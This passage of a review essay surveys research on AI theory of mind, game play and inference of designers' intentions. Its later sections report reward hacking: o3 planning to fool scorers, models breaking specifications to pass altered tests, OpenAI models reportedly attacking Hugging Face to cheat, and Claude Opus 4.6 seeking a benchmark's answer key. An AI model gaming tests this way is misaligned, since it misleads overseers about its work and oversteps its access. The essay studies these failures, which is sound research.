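*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) also tests planning, but without conversation. The model controls events in a story like Sally's and has to give a character a particular belief by moving people and objects between rooms, putting things in containers or changing the state of an object. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, the model can send them both there, take Liam out and then move Ava. Some goals involve beliefs about beliefs, such as making Liam believe that Ava believes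 something. The characters always go where the model sends them.

The researchers gave six models 600 tasks, each with one to three such goals, in settings that included a hospital and a wedding reception. For each task, they also wrote a story in which the same beliefs arise, and asked the models questions about it. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The table gives the pass rates for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

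| Model | Creating the beliefs | Answering questions about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

Among the four stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions and the worst at creating beliefs, while GPT-5 was the reverse. GPT-5 also completed 74 tasks for which it had failed the matching questions. One possible reason is that a model can choose a simple sequence of events when it acts, but has to follow whatever story it receives when it answers questions. A model's score on questions is a poor guide to how well it can act on the same kind of knowledge.

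Forty people who had passed two easy qualifying tasks attempted the tasks with a drag-and-drop interface. On the false-belief tasks, they scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Slater and colleagues say that GPT-5 was less consistent than people across settings. The standard deviation of its pass rate on these tasks was about 4 percentage points, compared with about 2 for people. With only 88 such tasks in each setting, that difference could easily be due to chance.

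Models have been able to plan around simple false beliefs since at least August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. But a model can solve many of these tasks by assuming that characters believe whatever they last saw, and none of the tasks requires it to work out what anyone wants.

### Opponents who adapt

In a competitive game, a player also has to consider that the opponent is trying to predict them. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared 251 people with 2,099 AI agents in two such games. The agents were separate runs of only four models, tested between August and October 2025, so the large number makes the measurements more precise but doesn't widen the range of systems tested.

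In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk, while a computer-controlled employer chooses whether to inspect. The player earns points by anticipating the employer, and the employer is programmed to adapt to the player's expectations. Some agents received an extra instruction to predict the employer's choice before making their own. The table shows the average payoff per round over 150 rounds.

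| Player | Ordinary instructions | Told to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | – |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

The extra instruction seems to have made these models think about their opponent, but part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, yet both earned much more with the instruction. DeepSeek had worked in only 1% of rounds without it, which makes an employee very easy to catch, and this rose to 40% with it. Varying its choices may have helped DeepSeek more than any insight into the employer.

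The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three kinds of program. The simplest doesn't model the player's thinking, and each of the others models the player as one level simpler than itself. GPT-5 did better than people against all three, and its lead was largest against the most sophisticated one. But people had three seconds for each move, while GPT-5 was given the past moves in its prompt and could reason before choosing.

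Sohail and colleagues also tried to identify the players' strategies by fitting mathematical models to their choices. In the inspection game, the model that best fit both people and GPT-5 describes a player who considers how their choices will influence the opponent. When the researchers used the fitted models to simulate new games, the simulated people behaved much like the real ones. The simulated GPT-5 changed its choice in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for the real one, so the model does not fully describe how GPT-5 plays.

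When the opponent is a program, researchers can look up what it believes. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used this to test GPT-5.4 on a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. From the record of earlier rounds, GPT-5.4 had to estimate how likely the opponent thought it was to choose each place. Its estimates were typically off by about 16 percentage points, while always answering 50% would have been off by only about 11. Always answering 50% is hard to beat because the opponents' beliefs were usually close to 50%. But a predictor trained for the task beat it using the same records, so the records contained useful information.

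When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's true belief, it chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36 when it relied on its own estimate. This suggests it was much better at using a belief than at inferring one. Using a belief is fairly easy in this game, though, since a hider who knows that the seeker expects "left" only has to go right. The 54 decisions also came from just six matches.

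*Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in several recent models. The models predicted people's choices in one economic game almost as well as other people could, but they didn't improve over repeated rounds. In a second game, they failed to apply what they should have learned about the same player's motives.

### Beliefs about beliefs

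*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tests how well GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro follow beliefs about other people's beliefs. The first two are the newest models in these studies. A typical question is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is.

A question with four levels of belief can be easy to answer. If all four people watched a cake go into the fridge together, the answer is the fridge. A study by You and colleagues therefore counted how many separate events determine the answer to each question. In Hi-ToM, an earlier benchmark, only 3 of the 120 questions with four levels of belief depended on four different events. High scores on questions that depend on fewer events can greatly exaggerate how well a model, or a person, keeps track of several points of view.

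The researchers wrote new stories in which each level depends on a different event. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models had to respond without reasoning first.

| Model | One level | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92% | 62% | 59% | 33% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 33% | 43% | 16% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 35% | 41% | 17% | 16% |
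| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60% | 49% | 33% | 15% | 14% |

These scores understate what the models can do. With extended reasoning, they averaged 61% at four levels and 58% at five. Opus 5.5's 70% on one-level questions is low for such a strong model, but it correctly answered 93% of the one-level questions about prose stories when the researchers asked it to think step by step.

People did even worse on these questions. In a small pilot study with three stories, they answered 7% of the four-level questions correctly, compared with 42% when fewer events determined the answer. They couldn't reread the stories, while the models had access to the full text, so the comparison doesn't show that the models reason better about other minds. But people have theory of mind, so failing such questions isn't a sign of lacking it.

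You et al. studied these mistakes in two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On four-level questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's would have been correct for a shallower version of the question. For instance, the models had often worked out what Amy thinks Ben thinks and stopped there.

### Dividing the work with a program

Some researchers have the language model describe the situation and leave the inference to a conventional program. One such hybrid is LIRAS, which Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) present in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. It takes written instructions and pictures of someone moving around a grid, and works in four steps:

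1. A language model turns the instructions into a formal description of the objects, the possible actions and their effects.
2. It lists what the person might want or believe and what their actions might cost them.
3. It reads the pictures square by square to work out what the person did.
4. A separate program uses inverse planning to calculate which wants, beliefs and costs would best explain those actions.

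Researchers therefore don't have to build a new model by hand for every situation, as Baker and colleagues did for their food trucks. Ying and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the first three steps and compared the results with human judgments on several tasks, including the food trucks, an astronaut who collects packages while crossing difficult terrain, and mazes in which a player needs keys to reach a gem. The table shows the correlations with people's judgments.

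| Task | LIRAS | o3 alone | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Mazes: each key works once | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Mazes: keys can be reused | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Mazes: keys fit doors of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.12 |

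LIRAS, in which Gemini describes a problem formally and a program solves it, did far better than Gemini itself. When the researchers kept the formal descriptions but had Gemini do the last step instead of the program, the correlation for beliefs about food trucks fell from 0.80 to 0.03.

The maze in which keys can be reused shows why o3 sometimes fell behind. In one scene, the player walks up and turns right. People think the player is probably heading for gem B if each key works only once, but they think gems A and B are about equally likely if keys can be reused, because one key would then open both doors on the way to gem A. LIRAS made the same adjustment, while o3 and the other models working alone still chose only gem B.

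LIRAS requires a world that divides neatly into squares and instructions that state the rules and list the possible actions. A player in an unfamiliar game has neither, so a hybrid like LIRAS would first have to discover the rules, as Schema does. The models in the comparison are also from 2024 and 2025.

You and colleagues tried a simpler hybrid with the four models in their test. The language model reads a story once and records who saw each event and who knew that they saw it. A short program then looks up the answer to each question. With extended reasoning, the hybrid raised average accuracy from 61% to 83% at four levels and from 58% to 86% at five. On a sample of 90 questions, the program answered every question correctly when the researchers supplied correct records, so the hybrid's mistakes on that sample came from the language models' reading of the stories.

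The program itself mattered less for the strongest models. When the researchers asked the language models to apply the program's rules themselves, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as the hybrid, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash fell to 29% and 34%.

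## Whether AI systems infer what a task's maker intended

The maker of a game or task usually doesn't appear in it, whereas a story about Sally at least describes what she does. A model therefore has to infer what the maker intended from the task itself and from general knowledge of how people make such things.

The clearest evidence would come from keeping the scene the same and changing what the AI system believes about how the scene came about, as with human players and the fallen sword. Suppose a key lies beside the left of two doors. The system might learn that a helpful designer put it there, that somebody dropped it, or that a designer put it there to mislead players. If the system has a model of the designer, it should try the left door first in the helpful case, have little preference when somebody dropped the key, and try the right door first in the misleading case. A system that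 has learned only that keys tend to lie near their doors will try the left door first in all three cases.

The wording could also affect the result, since any mention of trickery might make a system avoid whatever stands out in the scene. Researchers could check for this by adding a version in which the designer meant to mislead players about something else in the room. A harder test would leave out the explanation, so that the system had to judge from the scene whether the key's position was deliberate.

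The evidence below about AI systems is less direct. Some of it comes from long games made for people, and some from tasks where getting a high score conflicts with the task's evident purpose.

### Hints in text adventures

In the 1980s, Infocom published text-only adventure games, which people play by typing commands. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) had language models play 25 of them. One game can take a person more than 30 hours and hundreds of precise actions. The models had up to 500 steps per game and could go back to any earlier point, but had no tools or notepad.

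Infocom also published official hint booklets, which give graded and often cryptic clues instead of a walkthrough. The models played each game once without the booklets and once with all of them in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of each game's essential puzzles and milestones that the models completed.

| Model | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34% | 68% |
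| Grok 4 | 31% | 61% |
| o3 | 31% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 18% |

The five stronger models in the table gained about 30 points or more from the hints, and the two weakest gained less than 10. To use a cryptic clue, a player has to work out which object or room it refers to. But a hint booklet states the designer's intention, so these gains show that the models could apply an intention they were given. The scores without hints are more relevant to whether they could infer one.

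Those scores were low, but often for reasons that have little to do with inferring the designer's intentions. As the game history grew, models treated items as picked up when they weren't, or walked in circles. In *Wishbringer*, most of them climbed a cliff and then couldn't get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just taken. A model that fails in this way may still be able to infer why the designer put the cliff there. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

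Phan and colleagues used their own measure of progress because the games' points measure it poorly. Infocom's designers often gave points for exploring or to make a game worth replaying, so a player who assumed the goal was to score points would have misunderstood what the designers intended.

### Claude and Gemini in Pokémon

The *Pokémon* games are a more popular test. The player trains creatures, wins badges and finally beats a series of champions. The player has to work out what to do next from characters' remarks, blocked roads and odd-looking objects. Several AI systems have finished one of these games, with very different amounts of help.

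| Date | System and game | Help from the harness |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Pokémon Blue* | Data from the game's memory, a text map, helpers for planning routes and solving boulder puzzles |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, *Pokémon Red* | Labels for walkable squares, notes, a zoom tool, saved screenshots |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, *Pokémon FireRed* | Screenshots only, in a "minimal" harness |
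| September 2026 | Jev, *Pokémon Red* | Lists of options, a guide, coaching from Claude Opus 5 |

The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* describes the help Gemini received. Its developer was still changing the harness during a run, according to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, so the runs aren't a fair contest between companies. Jev is a program that chooses between listed options, not a language model. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports that it finished in under a week, with Opus 5 helping it out of dead ends. According to *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, a page by its developer, Mathiesen, Jev knew where to go next only because it had a guide. Its success is therefore almost no evidence about whether it can infer what the game's makers intended.

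The places where models got stuck are more informative. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a fan's account of the Claude runs, describes how Opus 4.5 searched an office building for a key card that lay on the floor. The harness labelled the card as an item or a character, but the model treated things on the ground as worthless and often dismissed the card as an irrelevant character. It spent more than 50,000 steps in the building, compared with 29,000 on the whole game up to that point. People who play such games assume that a designer who leaves an object on the floor of a large building wants somebody to find it.

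Later in the game, the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor. According to the fan's account, Opus 4.6 got stuck there for months because it couldn't see the switches. A reader who had followed the run disagreed, saying that the model noticed one tile looked different, sometimes guessed it was a switch, and at other times dismissed it as "floor decoration". If the reader is right, the model saw the difference but didn't consider why a designer would draw one tile differently in a room full of boulders. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game, though it took nearly a day to push one boulder towards a switch it had already recorded in its notes.

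Opus 4.7 also seems to have followed the designer's plan too faithfully. Another reader describes it struggling in a dark tunnel and leaving to get the ability that lights it up. Human players need this ability to see the path, but the harness already marked the walkable squares for the model, so the trip only wasted time. The model may have reasoned that a dark tunnel needs a light, or it may have remembered from a walkthrough that players fetch one.

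### Remembering the designer's plan

Memory is a serious alternative explanation for all of these successes. *Pokémon Red* and its remake *FireRed* are among the best documented games, and both Claude and Gemini have referred to facts about them that hadn't yet appeared on screen.

Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had finished *FireRed* from screenshots alone but didn't publish the harness. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a blogger's attempt to reproduce the start of the run with a home-made harness and a Chinese fan translation of the game. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 decisions, at a cost of $65.40. Its instructions were to rely only on the screen and its own notes. Yet at turn 78 it wrote that its rival would choose a particular creature and that it would have to collect an item called Oak's Parcel, which it didn't receive until turn 219.

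A player could infer from a game's structure that an errand is coming, but not the parcel's name. The blogger then ran Fable 5 on *Pokémon Crystal*, which is set in another region. In 763 turns and three fresh starts, the model never got past an early road, although it had correctly worked out that players can jump down the road's ledges but not climb them. The blogger concludes that the model plays well where its memory is detailed.

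That is plausible, but it rests on one run of each game, and the early road in *Crystal* may be harder to navigate. Language models can finish *Crystal*. Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final opponent, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. The blogger proposes a better test, a version of the game with an altered map, where remembering the original would mislead the model.

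The newest result comes from a different kind of game, a large commercial one of the sort that Togelius and colleagues had in mind. On 2 December 2026, a team led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore announced Lumine 2, a general game-playing agent that finished *Cyberpunk 2077* within 24 hours. Kaneko (2026), in *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる*, adds that the agent's performance varies a lot between games and that it can be clumsy. *Cyberpunk 2077* came out in 2020, so a model could have learned a great deal about it from guides.

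### Treating a score as evidence

A designer can also tell an AI system what to do by giving it a score to maximise. The score will leave things out, because nobody can foresee every situation. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the score as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. Their method is a relative of inverse planning. The observed action is now the designer's choice of a score, and the robot asks which aims would have made that choice sensible:

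P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here w* is what the designer truly wants, written as a list of weights, such as minus 3 for each square of grass. The designer's stated score is w̃, and M̃ is the environment the designer was thinking of. The path the robot would take there if it followed the stated score is ξ, and φ(ξ) counts what the path contains. Multiplying these counts by the true weights and adding them up gives the path's true value, and E is the average over the paths the robot might take. A designer is therefore more likely to write a score that leads to good behaviour in M̃, and β measures how reliably the designer manages this. Bayes' rule turns the formula around:

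P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) × P(w*)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of Alice, who programs a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths to a target. The numbers here are illustrative. On Alice's map, the direct route has two squares of dirt and two of grass, and a detour has six squares of dirt. Alice's scoring rule deducts 1 point for every square the robot crosses and another 3 for each square of grass. It has no extra penalty for lava, because she never thought of lava.

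The robot at first considers it equally likely that Alice really minds about grass and that she doesn't. Suppose she could have written a score with or without the grass penalty, and that the robot always takes the best path under its score. It takes the detour if the score includes the penalty and the direct route otherwise.

| What Alice truly wants | True value of the detour | True value of the direct route | Chance that she writes the penalty (β = 1) |
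|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 3 points extra | −6 | −10 | 0.98 |
| Grass doesn't matter | −6 | −4 | 0.12 |

After seeing the penalty, the robot puts the probability that Alice minds about grass at 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), or about 89%.

But the robot can't learn whether Alice minds lava. Say it initially thinks there is a 50% chance that she would want to take off 20 points for a square of lava and a 50% chance that she wouldn't mind it. Her map has no lava, so the robot would take the same path with or without a lava penalty in the score. Alice was therefore just as likely to leave the penalty out if she hates lava as if she doesn't, and the probability stays at 50%.

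Now the robot arrives somewhere new, where the direct route has three squares of dirt and one of lava, and the detour again has six squares of dirt. A robot that takes the score literally crosses the lava, since it loses 4 points that way instead of 6. A robot that allows for its uncertainty expects to lose 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 14 points by crossing, so it goes around.

This reasoning also explains when an omission is informative. In Colas and colleagues' model, an adviser's silence about green blocks should count as evidence because the adviser has played the game, but Alice's silence about lava is not evidence because she had no occasion to mention it. *Inverse Reward Design* compares its method to the way listeners take "some of the apples are red" to imply that not all are.

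In simulations, robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the score literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when Alice based her score on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The others had to infer Alice's aims from behaviour planned on terrain the classifier had already labelled, which made it harder to work out what they should be uncertain about.

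These robots chose their routes by planning for the worst of the aims that Alice might have had. In the example, such a robot would go around the lava even if it estimated only a 5% chance that Alice minded, although crossing would lose just 5 points on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would also stay away from an unexpected pot of gold, and suggest that robots ask the designer in such cases. The robot also needs to know which environment the designer had in mind. The experiments used a simulated designer, so they don't show whether the formula describes the mistakes that real designers make.

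### Knowing the purpose and not following it

When a system gets a high score in a way its designer didn't want, AI researchers call it *reward hacking*. In a well-known early case, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The program failed to infer its designer's intention because, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it couldn't have known what people meant by a race.

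Language models know far more about what people want, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, argues that their reward hacking often doesn't come from misunderstanding the user's intention. In 2025, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program, and the model planned to fool the scoring system instead. When METR asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hack did fit the intention, so the same model seems to hack both when it recognises that a hack goes against the user's intention and when it doesn't.

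A model that can say afterwards what a task's maker intended may not have considered that intention while choosing what to do. Saxena and colleagues found that small models could identify a character's belief and then ignore it when predicting behaviour, and models might ignore a maker's intention in a similar way. METR also raises the possibility that models treat such tasks as puzzles in which unusual solutions are welcome.

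One test is to tell the model what the designer wants. METR added a sentence to the instructions for a task on which o3 usually planned to cheat, and ran each version 20 times.

| Added to the instructions | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Researchers will use the result to fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

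With 20 runs per condition, the difference between 80% and 95% is three runs and could easily be due to chance. But if o3 had cheated mainly because it misunderstood what the designer wanted, telling it should have reduced the cheating a lot, and it didn't. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one broad set of tasks, but in every run of one atypical research task that METR examined closely. On that kind of task, the model could see exactly how the scoring worked.

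### Impossible programming tasks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes the conflict between score and purpose explicit. It takes ordinary programming tasks, each with a written specification and automatic tests, and changes the tests to contradict the specification. If the correct count under the specification is 2, an altered test might accept only 3. A program can then pass only by violating the specification. The researchers told the models to put the specification first, so the ideal pass rate is zero.

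When one expected answer was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on realistic tasks with many files, but only 2.9% of the time on short, self-contained tasks. The next table shows how the wording of the instructions affected pass rates on tasks where two tests contradicted each other.

| Model and type of task | Looser instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short tasks | 92% | 1% |
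| o3, short tasks | over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, tasks with many files | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, tasks with many files | 55% | 50% |

The loosest instructions asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. A model that passed the tests may have guessed wrongly which of the two mattered more to the user. The strict instructions for short tasks told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. With these, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, which suggests that on short tasks it would respect the user's intention when it was stated clearly. On the larger tasks, a clear statement made much less difference, so misunderstanding can't be the main reason for the cheating that remained.

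The strict wording also gave the models an acceptable alternative to cheating, which may matter as much as clarity. When Zhong and colleagues let models hand a faulty task to a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Like players who assume that every locked door has a key, a model may cheat partly because it assumes that every task has a solution.

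### Findings from 2026

Newer models still do this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects results from the first three quarters of the year. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In July, OpenAI models attacked the website Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. The models seem unlikely to have thought that the tests' makers intended this.

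If reward hacking came mainly from misunderstanding, it should become rarer as models get better at understanding people. The evidence that Rogero reviews is mixed. The company Cursor found that more capable models generally reward hacked more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same trend, except in Claude models. On a benchmark called SpecBench, more capable models reward hacked less. These studies used different tasks, and a more capable model can understand a task better and also find more ways to cheat on it.

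Models' written reasoning doesn't establish whether they misjudged the designer's intent either. In a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification, and Thaman suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Such a model may have misjudged what the designer would accept, or it may have been excusing something it was going to do anyway.

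In the study closest to a direct test, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, then gave the model tasks on which these conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured what it believed the grader would reward, and did so more as its training progressed. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader and about people gives a much cleaner comparison than asking it afterwards. The result supports the view that o3 can distinguish what people want from what gets a high score and still choose the score. But the researchers supplied the beliefs, so the study doesn't show whether o3 would have inferred them from a task.

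### Recognising a test

A model that realises it is taking a test has inferred something about where the task came from, and perhaps about what its maker wants to measure. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes done this during BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web. According to Rogero, the model worked out which benchmark the questions came from and then looked for the benchmark's answers. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and 16 failed ones.

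This is strong evidence that the model inferred where the task came from, because it identified the particular benchmark and didn't just notice that the task seemed artificial. It is also another case of a model understanding what a task's maker wanted and not doing it, since someone who writes questions to test web research plainly doesn't want the model to look up the answer key.

Eighteen attempts don't show how reliably the model can recognise tests, because a model that flagged every request as a test would also catch every real one. Researchers need to mix tests with ordinary requests and count both the tests the model misses and the ordinary requests it flags. Suppose a model flags 90% of tests and 10% of ordinary requests, and one request in 20 is a test. Only 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%, of the requests it flags will be tests.

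Recognition also makes the other results harder to interpret. METR admits that its appeal to Alzheimer's research was contrived and that o3 could probably detect this, so the model might have behaved differently if patients had seemed to depend on the outcome. Researchers studying how a model responds to a designer's intention therefore also need to know who it infers the designer is.
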